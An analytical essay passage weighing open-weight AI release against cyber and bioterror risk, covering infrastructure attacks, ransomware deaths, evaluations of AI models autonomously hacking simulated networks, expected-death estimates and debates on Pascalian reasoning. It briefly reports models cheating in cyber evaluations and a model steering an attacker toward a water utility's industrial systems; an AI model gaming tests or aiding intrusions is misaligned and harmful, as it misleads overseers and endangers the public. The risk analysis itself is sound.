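Triton, malicious software that investigators found at a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, was potentially deadlier. It could disable the system that shuts a plant down automatically when conditions become dangerous. Disabling that system removes a protection against accidents, though it doesn't cause one. The intruders had entered the company's network as early as 2014. They were discovered after they set off shutdowns, apparently by mistake. Nobody was hurt. In 2020 the US Treasury sanctioned a Russian government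 research institute that it linked to the attack.

None of these attacks is known to have killed anyone, although skilled teams had months or years to prepare. To cause a disaster, attackers who have broken into a company's office computers still have to reach the machines that control the equipment, understand that particular plant, and get past safety devices and staff who can intervene by hand, as Ukrainian engineers did in 2015. This supports the skeptics' view that practical barriers matter even when no laboratory is needed. The absence of known deaths is weaker evidence about how many people such an attack could kill, because Russia may not have wanted to kill anyone.

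These attacks also show that the danger existed before AI, at least from states. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, was probably in development by 2005. Publishing an AI model adds little to what Sandworm could already do. It might add much more to what a criminal gang or a lone hacker can do, so 1a3orn's substitution principle again depends on the attacker.

### Deaths from hospital ransomware

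Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation out of its own computers until it pays. The criminals who use it want money, but they have probably killed dozens of hospital patients. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) studied the effects of these attacks on American hospitals by matching a database of attacks with claims to Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. According to the main results, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), hospital volume fell by 17 to 24 per cent in the first week, and deaths in hospital rose by 34 to 38 per cent among patients already there when the attack began.

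SecureWorld (2024) reported that about three in every 100 Medicare patients admitted to hospital normally die there, and that the number rises to four during a ransomware attack. On this estimate, ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. The full toll is probably higher, because the estimate leaves out patients with other insurance or none. Neighbouring hospitals also come under strain. The American Hospital Association (2023) described a study of a month-long attack on four hospitals in 2021, during which two nearby emergency departments had more patients, longer waits and more stroke cases.

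If an attack caused one extra death per 100 patients, killing 1,000 people would require disabling hundreds of hospitals at once, with about 100,000 patients among them. The death rate might be higher in an attack on that scale, however, because few working hospitals would be left to take the patients.

There are far more criminal hackers than bioterrorists. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to August 2026 and judged 80 of them nationally significant, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. Because there are so many cyberattacks to examine, the absence of attempts at mass murder among them is better evidence about motive than the few biological attacks are. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will probably not change what attackers want,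 though it will make them faster and more efficient.

The objection that would-be mass murderers are rare is therefore strong, but it applies less to deaths that nobody intends. A gang that locks a hospital's computers only has to be indifferent to the patients, and if a model helped more gangs do this, people would die. Those deaths would probably come a few at a time, so they are a reason to worry about open models but a poor example of tail risk.

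### What AI models can do in simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, builds simulated computer networks and tests whether AI models can take them over without human help. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a small company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In May a newer version of the model also completed "Cooling Tower", which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. "Cooling Tower" is the AISI test that most resembles the attacks on Ukraine and the Saudi plant.

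Both networks were easy targets, with deliberate weaknesses and nobody defending them. AISI then built "Zero Energy", which has stronger protections and no planted route in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that the two OpenAI models had taken over the network in every completed run. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that the institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it the first time AISI used it.

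| Date in 2026 | Model | Weights | Simulated network | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | Closed | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | Closed | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | Closed | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| July–August | Kimi K3 | Open | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | Zero Energy | None |
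| December | GPT-6 Astra | Closed | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Both OpenAI models formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier networks. These results are strong evidence that the best models can now supply much of a hacker's skill.

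The test was still easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no security team watching for intruders. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* explains that a setup error also let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended, though without login details. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, says the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he adds that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

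AISI calls the December results "a floor, not a ceiling", since a bigger budget or a human operator might improve them. But the results could also overstate the danger. In July AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all its cyber evaluations, so a high score doesn't always mean that a model did the task as intended. And the models in Zero Energy had to take control of a research company's computers, but didn't have to make any physical equipment dangerous, the stage at which the 2016 attack in Kyiv fell short.

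### A real attempt on a water utility

An intrusion in Mexico shows how these abilities work outside a simulation. *AI in the Breach*, by Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, describes how an unknown attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models against several Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026. One of the targets was a municipal water and drainage utility.

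Cybersecurity Help's *Hackers target Mexican water utility in AI-driven campaign* reports that the attacker got into the utility's office network in January but failed to break into the network that runs its industrial systems. According to WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), Claude identified a system connected to the industrial equipment as a valuable target, although the attacker had not explicitly asked it to look for one. An attacker with no apparent plan to reach industrial equipment could therefore learn about it from a model.

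The model gave the attacker some of the knowledge that used to require a specialist, but he still lacked access to the water controls. Even with access, he would have needed to understand how the utility treats and moves its water before he could endanger anyone. The case also shows a limit of closed weights, since both companies controlled their models and the attacker still used them to get into the office network.

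### How far open models lag

The best results in the table come from closed models, whose public versions have safeguards. The question for open release is how soon anyone will be able to download a model with the same ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that the leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

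AISI got these figures by finding the earlier closed model that each open model matched. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. AISI gives more weight to the short tasks because it had few simulated networks to compare. It also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so it may have slightly overstated the lag.

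Kimi K3, released in July, narrowed the gap on one measure. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American study, found that K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. But one success is a weak basis for comparison. On average, K3 reached step 17 of 32, roughly as far as Opus 4.6, while the leading American models reached 28.5. In a separate test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, K3 achieved full control in none of the 41 tasks, while the leading models averaged 20.

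A newer estimate comes from the research organisation Epoch AI. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that GLM-5.3, the strongest open model on Epoch's index, scores as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. The gap hasn't necessarily widened since July, because Epoch and AISI measure ability differently. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports a British forecast that in 2027 open models may have abilities comparable to those of the Astra models.

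The lag matters because effective safeguards disappear when it ends. In the joint study, K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks, whereas the institutes had to switch off the American models' safeguards before they could test those models at full strength.

### Repeated attacks and patches

Software attacks are cheap to repeat. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt on one of its networks cost about $46 with GLM-5.2. Suppose that a model succeeds against a certain kind of network one time in ten, as K3 did on The Last Ones, and that attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is

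**1 − 0.9^10 = 65 per cent**

After 30 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 96 per cent. A biological attacker who fails may lose months of work, while a hacker can try again the same afternoon or move on to another company. The number of attempts in the expected-deaths formula can therefore grow even if the number of attackers does not.

But failed attempts alert defenders, which is one reason some people expect hacking to give early warning of AI's dangers. If each failure has an even chance of leading the defenders to shut the attacker out for good, his chance of ever getting in falls to 18 per cent, however many times he is prepared to try. A software company can also send the same fix to every customer, which is much faster than developing and distributing a vaccine.

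Not everyone installs patches, and older industrial systems are often difficult to patch. Energy companies still run equipment that was not designed to connect to the internet. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* says the NCSC has recorded several intrusions since September involving autonomous AI tools, at a time when some such tools have become free to download. These attacks exploited simple weaknesses that organisations had neglected for years. Haigh now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, but a water utility with a small technical staff may be unable to do so.

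Delaying a model's release is more useful against hacking than against biological attacks, because defenders can repair software. In six months they can find and fix many flaws with the best closed models, but six months is too short to prepare for an unknown virus. Defenders' ability to make repairs also makes a permanent ban harder to justify. A company testing its own network needs much the same abilities as an intruder, and some defenders rely on open models, as Hugging Face did when OpenAI's agents attacked it. The objection that worst-case reasoning would ban useful technology is therefore stronger for hacking than for biology, but it is not an argument against testing a model before release or briefly delaying it.

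The objection about practical barriers weakens the most for cyberattacks. Breaking into a network used to be difficult largely because it took skill, which models can increasingly supply. The remaining barriers, such as knowledge of a particular plant and its physical safety systems, do little to prevent an intrusion, but they make it much harder for one to kill thousands of people. The claim that the danger existed before AI remains convincing for states but becomes less convincing for gangs and individuals as open models improve. For mass-casualty attacks, the skeptics' best evidence is still that few of the many people who can already hack have tried to kill anyone.

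## The estimate of 100,000 deaths a year and the charge of Pascalian reasoning

Even if very few people would attempt mass murder, a small chance of success multiplied by millions of deaths can give a large expected death toll. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that publishing the weights of models able to help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. Skeptics can call such estimates Pascalian, meaning that a tiny probability dominates the decision only because it is multiplied by an enormous harm.

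### Greenblatt's estimate

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, Greenblatt considers models that can significantly help someone with a basic technical education, such as a science degree, make and use a biological weapon. Anthropic said when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 that it could not rule out that the model had this ability. Greenblatt compares a world where anyone can download such a model with one where only closed models have the ability and good safeguards stop them from helping attackers.

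Most of the deaths in his estimate come from a small chance of a very large pandemic. He puts the toll of COVID-19 at about 30 million and thinks the open models would raise the chance of a similar pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year. At exactly 0.1 per cent, the result is

**30,000,000 × 0.1% = 30,000 deaths a year**

To reach 100,000 with the same death toll, the added chance must be about 0.33 per cent a year, or one extra pandemic every 300 years. That is a generous reading of "somewhat more than 0.1%". A higher average death toll may explain part of the gap, because Greenblatt notes that a few extreme pandemics account for much of the expected harm and that one attack might inspire others. An added chance of 0.15 per cent a year and an average of 67 million deaths would also give 100,000. He does not say which combination he meant, and he calls the estimate very uncertain, so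 it is best treated as an order of magnitude.

He doesn't derive the 0.1 per cent either. He says it depends heavily on how many bioterrorists are at least slightly competent, and that he understands his estimate to be similar to those of experts in the field. One reader asked how he had arrived at the figure and thought it too low.

Greenblatt then values each life at $1 million to $10 million, partly to allow for the wider economic damage of a pandemic, which puts the yearly harm at $100 billion to $1 trillion. Publishing the weights would have to raise economic output by roughly 0.1 to 1 per cent, compared with offering the same model in closed form, to justify that harm on ordinary economic grounds. He doubts that it would.

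### Why he would not campaign against release

Greenblatt nevertheless concludes that people who worry most about AI takeover, in which AI systems escape human control and seize power, should not campaign against publishing such models. He puts the chance of a takeover at roughly 30 per cent and expects takeover and other dangers to kill perhaps 20 per cent of humanity on average. Open weights let researchers outside the AI companies study a model's internal workings and retrain it. Open weights also make the public more aware of what AI can do. He thinks these benefits probably reduce the later danger enough to outweigh the deaths from bioterrorism. He also thinks a fight with the many supporters of open models would use up a lot of political influence.

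Greenblatt does not endorse release. He calls the deaths "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit, and says that a company publishing such a model on its own authority would be acting aggressively. He wants developers to test their models properly, remove virology from the training data and lobby for stricter screening of DNA orders. He also thinks open weights will probably do more harm than good once models can speed up AI research by about half, or can copy themselves and survive without human help.

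Greenblatt's case for tolerating release depends on a smaller number than his case for the danger. Twenty per cent of eight billion people is 1.6 billion expected deaths. If a year of open release causes 100,000 deaths, it breaks even if it lowers that total by about 1 part in 16,000. He may believe the reduction is much larger, but he gives no estimate and says it depends on tricky questions about the value of extra safety research. Anyone who finds his pandemic estimate too speculative should object at least as strongly to the benefit he sets against it.

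One reader doubted the benefit to safety research because safety researchers had hardly used the weights of DeepSeek's largest models. They mostly worked with much smaller models, which will take longer to become dangerous. Developers could therefore provide most of the research benefit, the reader argued, without publishing their most capable systems. Greenblatt agreed that the benefit was uncertain but expected researchers to use larger models in future. Another reader thought that a wave of bioterrorism might impair society's judgement just as it had to make critical decisions about AI.

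### Righetti's six factors

Righetti's model of lone attackers includes groups of up to five people, and he counts an outbreak as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000. The table gives his central estimates for today and for a future in which AI is a good laboratory coach and planner and nobody has added safeguards.

| Factor | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everybody else |
|---|---|---|---|
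| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus in a laboratory | 20%, rising to 40% | 1%, rising to 11% | 0.1%, rising to 1% |
| Would get past screening, police and other practical obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million people | 0.3 | 0.03, rising to 0.06 | 0.01, rising to 0.02 |

(Righetti's summary tables label the third row as the share who would be caught or stopped, but his calculation uses it as the share who would succeed.)

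Multiplying down each column and adding the results gives about a 0.8 per cent chance of an attack each year without the AI help. Righetti assumes that a fifth of attacks would cause an epidemic and that each epidemic would kill about 2.5 million people. In his simulations, which draw each factor at random from a range, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15 per cent today to 1.05 per cent with the AI coach. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

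AI also changes who poses the risk. On the table's figures, biology PhDs account for about three quarters of the attacks today. With the AI coach, they account for only a fifth, and science graduates account for about three fifths. Amodei worries that more skilled people may be less likely to want to kill. Righetti assumes the opposite, that PhDs are ten times as likely as science graduates to attempt an attack, because they know more about the possibility and have a better chance of success. If Amodei is right, Righetti's model understates the factor by which AI raises the risk.

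Willingness is the hardest factor to estimate. Righetti reviewed past cases of people seeking chemical, biological or similar weapons and asked who might have chosen a contagious virus if they could have made one. This suggested about 0.01 attempts a year per million science graduates. He also used attempts to assassinate American presidents, about 0.1 a year per million Americans, as a rough guide to how often people attempt extreme and difficult acts of violence. His ranges for PhDs and science graduates run from a tenth of his central figure to ten times it. He adds that governments may have private information, and some specialists told him that people in America try to make or obtain ricin more than 30 times as often as public records show.

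The factors also interact. Righetti found that if AI help let 10 per cent of science graduates make a virus and nothing else changed, expected deaths would stay below 10,000 a year. If the share willing to try also rose to one in a million, expected deaths would exceed 100,000. A skeptic can therefore accept that AI improves laboratory skill and still reject a high estimate, but has to explain why more people would not try an attack if it became easier.

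The estimate of 14,000 deaths applies only to a model that passes two tests Righetti describes. First, the model's help must enable an extra 10 per cent of science graduates to make an influenza virus within three months. Second, a panel of judges must rate the attack plans that graduates write with its help as satisfactory. Active Site's trial of mid-2025 models found no gain of this size in its simpler tasks, so the estimate should not be read as the harm from those models.

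### Comparing the two estimates

Righetti estimates an increase of 0.9 percentage points in the yearly chance of an epidemic, several times the increase Greenblatt estimates for a pandemic. But the average epidemic in Righetti's estimate kills a twelfth as many people as the average pandemic in Greenblatt's. These differences partly cancel out, so their estimates of expected yearly deaths are within a factor of ten of each other.

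Some of the remaining difference comes from how they summarise uncertainty. Righetti's figures are medians, while expected loss depends on the average. His 90 per cent range for the AI scenario runs from about 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year, and the high values pull the average well above the median. If the results follow a log-normal distribution, a common shape for a product of uncertain factors, the average is about four times the median, or nearly 60,000 deaths a year. But that average depends heavily on the extreme values, which have the least evidence.

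Six experts and five people with strong forecasting records reviewed Righetti's work. Their median estimates were somewhat lower than his, with the yearly chance of an epidemic rising from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent and deaths rising from 2,000 to 8,000. They had read his draft before answering, so their estimates do not independently confirm his. Some reviewers' 90 per cent ranges did not overlap.

### The expert survey

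In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimated this risk at 0.3 per cent a year, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Righetti co-wrote the survey and used its answers as evidence in his own report, so the two do not confirm the risk independently.

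In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the risk at 1.25 per cent a year if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4 per cent if the law also required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders, and AI companies kept their best models closed and guarded them against misuse. The experts judged these measures together, so the 0.85-point difference does not show how much closed weights alone would reduce the risk.

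Most participants expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. On the experts' own forecasts, the risk should then have been about 1.5 per cent. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters and experts later that year. The median estimate was still 0.3 per cent, even though the survey's definition was broader and included accidents and outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. After learning the results of Active Site's trial, the median participant lowered the estimate to 0.2 per cent.

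The two panels may simply have differed, or people may have decided that the virology test mattered less once a model had passed it. Either way, forecasts of what a future test result would mean seem unstable. In the later survey, the middle half of the first-round answers ran from 0.005 per cent to 1 per cent. If an outbreak killed 30 million people, that range would mean 1,500 to 300,000 expected deaths a year.

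### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

Blaise Pascal argued that a person should believe in God because even a small chance of eternal happiness outweighs anything the believer gives up. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009) applies this reasoning to a robbery. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with far more money. Pascal doesn't believe him. The mugger then claims to have magical powers and raises the promised reward until it outweighs Pascal's doubts. Pascal hands over the wallet because he always chooses the option with the highest expected value.

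The same trick works with threats. Suppose a stranger says he will kill a million people by magic unless we give him £50, and we put the chance that he can do it at 1 in a trillion. The expected loss is a millionth of a death, which we can ignore. If he instead threatens 100 quadrillion people in worlds we have never seen, and we keep the chance at 1 in a trillion, the expected loss is 100,000 deaths, the same as in Greenblatt's estimate.

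| Threat | Chance | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's added pandemic, over a year | 1 in 300 | 30 million | 100,000 |
| The stranger's magic | 1 in a trillion | 100 quadrillion | 100,000 |

Someone who looks only at expected deaths has to treat the two threats alike. This is fanaticism, and the stranger can exploit it because he can easily name a larger number. One reply is that we should believe him less as his claims grow, but our doubts would have to grow at least as fast as his numbers to keep the expected loss small.

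### The difficulty of rejecting fanaticism

Rejecting fanaticism, the obvious response, has awkward consequences of its own. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas describe a series of trades much like this one. A dying man has a ticket that guarantees him one more year of life. Someone offers to exchange it for a 99 per cent chance of ten years, which looks like a good deal. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and the chance by 0.99. After 2,000 trades he has a 1 in 540 million chance of an unimaginably long life, and will almost certainly die at once.

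There are only three possible answers, and all are hard to accept. If he was right to make every trade, and preferences should be consistent, then the last ticket is better than the first, which is fanaticism applied to a prize instead of a threat. If he should have stopped somewhere, then he should have refused a much longer life to avoid a slight reduction in his chances, however many years the next ticket offered. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity. The third answer is that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first, which abandons a basic rule of consistent choice.

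Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) argues that fanaticism is the least bad option. He points out that rejecting it can make the choice between two acts depend on facts that neither act affects, such as how well people lived in an ancient civilisation. It seems strange that a charity should need to know this to decide which of two projects would do more good.

Other philosophers accept timidity. Bradley Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), recommends treating sufficiently small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake, and Nicholas Smith has defended a similar rule. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon had already suggested ignoring chances below 1 in 10,000, because that was roughly a 56-year-old man's chance of dying in the next day, and such men did not worry about it.

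A threshold like this needs a rule about how to group risks. A risk of 0.3 per cent a year is about 1 in 120,000 a day, so someone who applied Buffon's threshold to each day separately would ignore it for a lifetime. The same mistake is possible when attackers are considered individually, since each may have a negligible chance of success even if their combined chance is not negligible. A sensible threshold therefore has to apply to the combined risk from a policy over the period it affects.

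### Whether a risk of 0.3 per cent is Pascalian

At a constant 0.3 per cent a year, slightly less than Greenblatt's total implies, the chance of at least one such pandemic in 30 years is

**1 − 0.997^30 = 8.6 per cent**

That is about the chance of drawing a king from a full pack of cards. The risk may not stay constant, because better models would raise it and better defences would lower it. If new defences ended the danger after ten years, the total chance would be about 3 per cent. At Greenblatt's lower figure of 0.1 per cent a year, the chance over 30 years would also be about 3 per cent, and none of these probabilities is small enough to be Pascalian.

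Governments already plan for risks with probabilities of this size. American flood maps mark areas with a 1 per cent chance of flooding in a given year and others with a 0.2 per cent chance, and officials can decide whether to build a flood wall without a theory of fanaticism. Wilkinson and Monton disagree about whether to act on the tiny chance that the stranger has magic powers, but both can give a 1 in 300 chance its full weight, as could Buffon.

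The harm in these estimates is also limited and has precedents. COVID-19 and the 1918 influenza pandemic show roughly what a severe pandemic does, whereas the mugger in Pascal's mugging can threaten any amount of harm. The charge of fanaticism therefore fails against Greenblatt's estimate of the danger if the added chance is near 0.1 per cent a year.

The charge fits some other arguments better. If someone puts the chance that an open model leads to human extinction at 1 in a trillion and counts 100 quadrillion people who might otherwise live in the future, the case for a ban depends on the same arithmetic as the stranger's threat. Narayanan and Kapoor apply their comparison with Pascal to this kind of reasoning about extinction. They discuss a 1 per cent chance of a lesser catastrophe separately, and there they object that nobody can justify the 1 per cent.

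### How well grounded the numbers are

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, write about AI causing human extinction, not about bioterrorism. But they use restrictions on open models as an example of a policy that needs a better justification than a forecaster's guess. The people who benefit from open models would bear much of the burden of these restrictions, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject.

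Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways to support a probability. A forecaster can count similar past events, as car insurers do, or calculate the probability from a reliable theory, as astronomers partly do when they estimate the risk of a large asteroid impact from the frequency of small ones. The third way is to rely on judgement, which in their view produces guesses that people mistake for measurements because they are expressed as numbers.

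Narayanan and Kapoor show that even a good track record is almost no reason to trust a forecaster's estimates of rare events. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never gives an answer below 1 per cent. The second greatly exaggerates some risks, but events that rare are a small part of what either of them forecasts, so their scores would be nearly identical. Telling them apart with 95 per cent confidence would take about a hundred million or a trillion forecasts, depending on the scoring method. An ordinary track record therefore can't show whether an expert who puts the yearly risk of an engineered pandemic at 0.3 per cent should have said 0.003 per cent.

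The risk of bioterrorism is easier to estimate than the risk of extinction by AI. Righetti could count biologists, use centuries of data on epidemics and specify a trial that would measure laboratory skill. He rates the evidence on the number of people and on the deaths in an epidemic as high, but the evidence on laboratory success, willingness to attack and the chance that a virus spreads as low. Because the estimate multiplies six factors, an error in any of these three changes the result by the same proportion. Estimating the factors separately shows which ones are guesses, but doesn't make them less uncertain.

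The forecasts that researchers could check give some support to both sides. Before Active Site published its results, the median virologist in Parry and colleagues' survey expected 40 per cent of novices with AI to complete the core tasks, and 5.2 per cent did. The median experienced forecaster expected 16 per cent, about three times the actual figure. If specialists can be so wrong about a laboratory exercise in their own field, their estimates of how many people want to start a pandemic deserve little confidence. But survey respondents revised their estimates after the trial, and the range of opinion narrowed considerably. Forecasts of human extinction are harder to correct in this way because nobody can run a trial to test them.

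### Leaving the number out

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Molly Hickman (2024) of the forecasting website Metaculus replies that people who refuse to give probabilities still rely on them. Calling a risk "negligible" is a claim about its size, made with a word that readers will interpret differently. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of possible risks and do good even if the danger is negligible, and Hickman asks what range they have in mind. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made the related point that if the estimates are so unreliable, governments should also check that their policies would work if the risk turned out to be high.

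A government deciding whether to allow a release relies on an implicit estimate of the risk, even if it doesn't state one. Suppose that publishing a model's weights brings $50 billion a year in extra benefits, and that the government values a life at $10 million. The benefits then equal 5,000 lives. If an engineered pandemic would kill 30 million people, allowing the release makes sense only if it adds less than a 1 in 6,000 chance of such a pandemic each year. A minister who approves the release for its benefits is acting as if the risk were below that level.

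This suggests that the minister only needs to know whether the added risk is above 1 in 6,000, or about 0.017 per cent. Estimates of 0.1 and 0.3 per cent are both well above that level, so she doesn't need to choose between them. But the middle half of answers in Parry and colleagues' survey runs from 0.005 to 1 per cent, so some fall below it. Reasonable people could therefore disagree about the release even if they agreed on its benefits, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a single median would give the decision false authority.

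Hickman also defends forecasting by pointing to its successes. In December 2021 the Metaculus community put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34 per cent, and raised it to 70 per cent about two weeks before the invasion. But Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters can predict geopolitical events of this kind, and the example doesn't show that anyone can distinguish a yearly risk of 0.3 per cent from one of 0.03 per cent.

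Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict freedom. This is a reasonable political principle, and it means that a weak estimate may not be enough to justify a ban, but it doesn't make the danger smaller.

The two sides agree more about defences that would work whichever estimate is right. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend making society more resilient and reducing uncertainty, and decline to put probabilities on their own predictions. The institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* adds that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so keeping capabilities from spreading gains little time. Greenblatt thinks that much better screening of DNA orders could remove most of the risk at the level of AI ability he discusses, though not once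 AI can help with advanced weapons research. Screening would be worthwhile whether the estimate is 0.03 or 0.3 per cent, and would also protect people from models that are already public.

### If there are ten times fewer attackers

If the number of people who try is wrong by some factor, the expected deaths are wrong by the same factor. The table varies that number by a factor of ten in each direction and holds everything else fixed. Righetti's column gives the expected deaths his AI scenario adds to those from today's risk.

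| Number of attackers | Greenblatt: added deaths a year | Greenblatt: yearly harm | Righetti: added deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times fewer | 10,000 | $10 billion to $100 billion | 1,200 |
| As estimated | 100,000 | $100 billion to $1 trillion | 12,000 |
| Ten times more | 1 million | $1 trillion to $10 trillion | 120,000 |

With a tenth as many attackers, a yearly risk of 0.3 per cent becomes 0.03 per cent, or about 0.9 per cent over 30 years. That is still far from Pascalian, but it could reverse Greenblatt's economic judgement. He doubted that open weights would add 0.1 to 1 per cent to output, but a gain of 0.01 to 0.1 per cent is much easier to believe. If the average outbreak also killed 2.5 million people, as Righetti assumes, rather than 30 million, Greenblatt's total would fall below 1,000 deaths a year.

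The record of past attacks cannot rule out any of the three rows. Skeptics who think attackers are very rare therefore have a better reply than the charge of fanaticism. They can accept the method and argue for the top row, where the benefits of publishing might well outweigh the deaths. Their opponents can answer that the bottom row is just as consistent with the evidence and raises the average far more than the top row lowers it.

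## Recombinant DNA, the Large Hadron Collider and the charge that any technology could be banned

Someone can accept that a yearly risk of 0.1 or 0.3 per cent deserves attention and still think that the argument against open weights would also justify banning most other technologies, since almost every useful technology could help somebody do harm. Biologists faced a possible catastrophe in the 1970s, when they first joined DNA from different species, and physicists faced another when they built two large particle colliders, but neither case ended in a ban.

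### The case against search engines

In *Propaganda or Science*, 1a3orn writes a parody that replaces language models with Google search, imagining that nobody invented PageRank, the method behind Google's early search engine, until 2020. The parody copies, almost word for word, Gopal and colleagues' defense of their Llama 2 exercise. They had argued that a model matters even if its information is available elsewhere, because "ease and apparent feasibility impact behavior".

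1a3orn makes the same complaint about another paper, which warned that AI laboratory assistants might tempt more people to try dangerous work by making it seem achievable. YouTube videos, textbooks and community laboratories that teach gene editing could give the same impression.

The parody shows that making an attack easier is not, by itself, a good enough reason to ban a technology. But it doesn't show that open models are as safe as search engines, because whether the argument for a ban is sound depends on how much easier each technology makes an attack. Nobody ran a trial to measure this when search engines were new. In Active Site's trial, five novices completed the core laboratory tasks using only the internet, so search may have helped would-be attackers more than the chatbots of 2025 did. If so, society accepted a sizeable uplift without noticing, and no disaster has followed so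 far.

### Sunstein's criticism of the precautionary principle

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes the charge more generally. *The Paralyzing Principle* (Sunstein 2002) distinguishes weak and strong versions of the precautionary principle, the idea that it is "better safe than sorry". The weak version lets governments act against a serious threat before they have full scientific proof, which Sunstein thinks no reasonable person could dispute. The strong version requires them to regulate whenever there is a barely plausible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the expense is high.

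Sunstein objects that the strong version forbids every option, including doing nothing. The principle "condemns the very steps that it requires", he wrote later in *Precautions & nature* (2008). A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. Long drug trials protect patients from bad medicines but also delay their access to good ones. Even spending money has risks. In 2001 American officials were arguing over a limit on arsenic in drinking water that would cost more than $200 million a year and might save over 100 lives annually, or as few as six. Some disputed estimates suggest that every $7 million spent on regulation leads to one death, because the expense makes people poorer and poorer people are less healthy. On that figure the limit could cause nearly 30 deaths a year.

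By this reasoning, anyone who wants developers to prove that releasing a model's weights is safe should also have to prove that withholding them is safe. A ban might delay a vaccine, deprive defenders of a tool or leave powerful AI in the hands of a few companies and governments. Sunstein thinks people overlook such risks because they notice losses more readily than benefits that never arrive.

Sunstein is right to criticize a rule that considers only one side's risks, but his criticism has little force against an estimate that considers both. Greenblatt, for example, weighed the expected deaths from release against its benefits and decided not to campaign against release. Sunstein would accept a revised principle that gives unlikely catastrophes careful attention and weighs all the risks according to the facts.

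### Recombinant DNA, from moratorium to exemption

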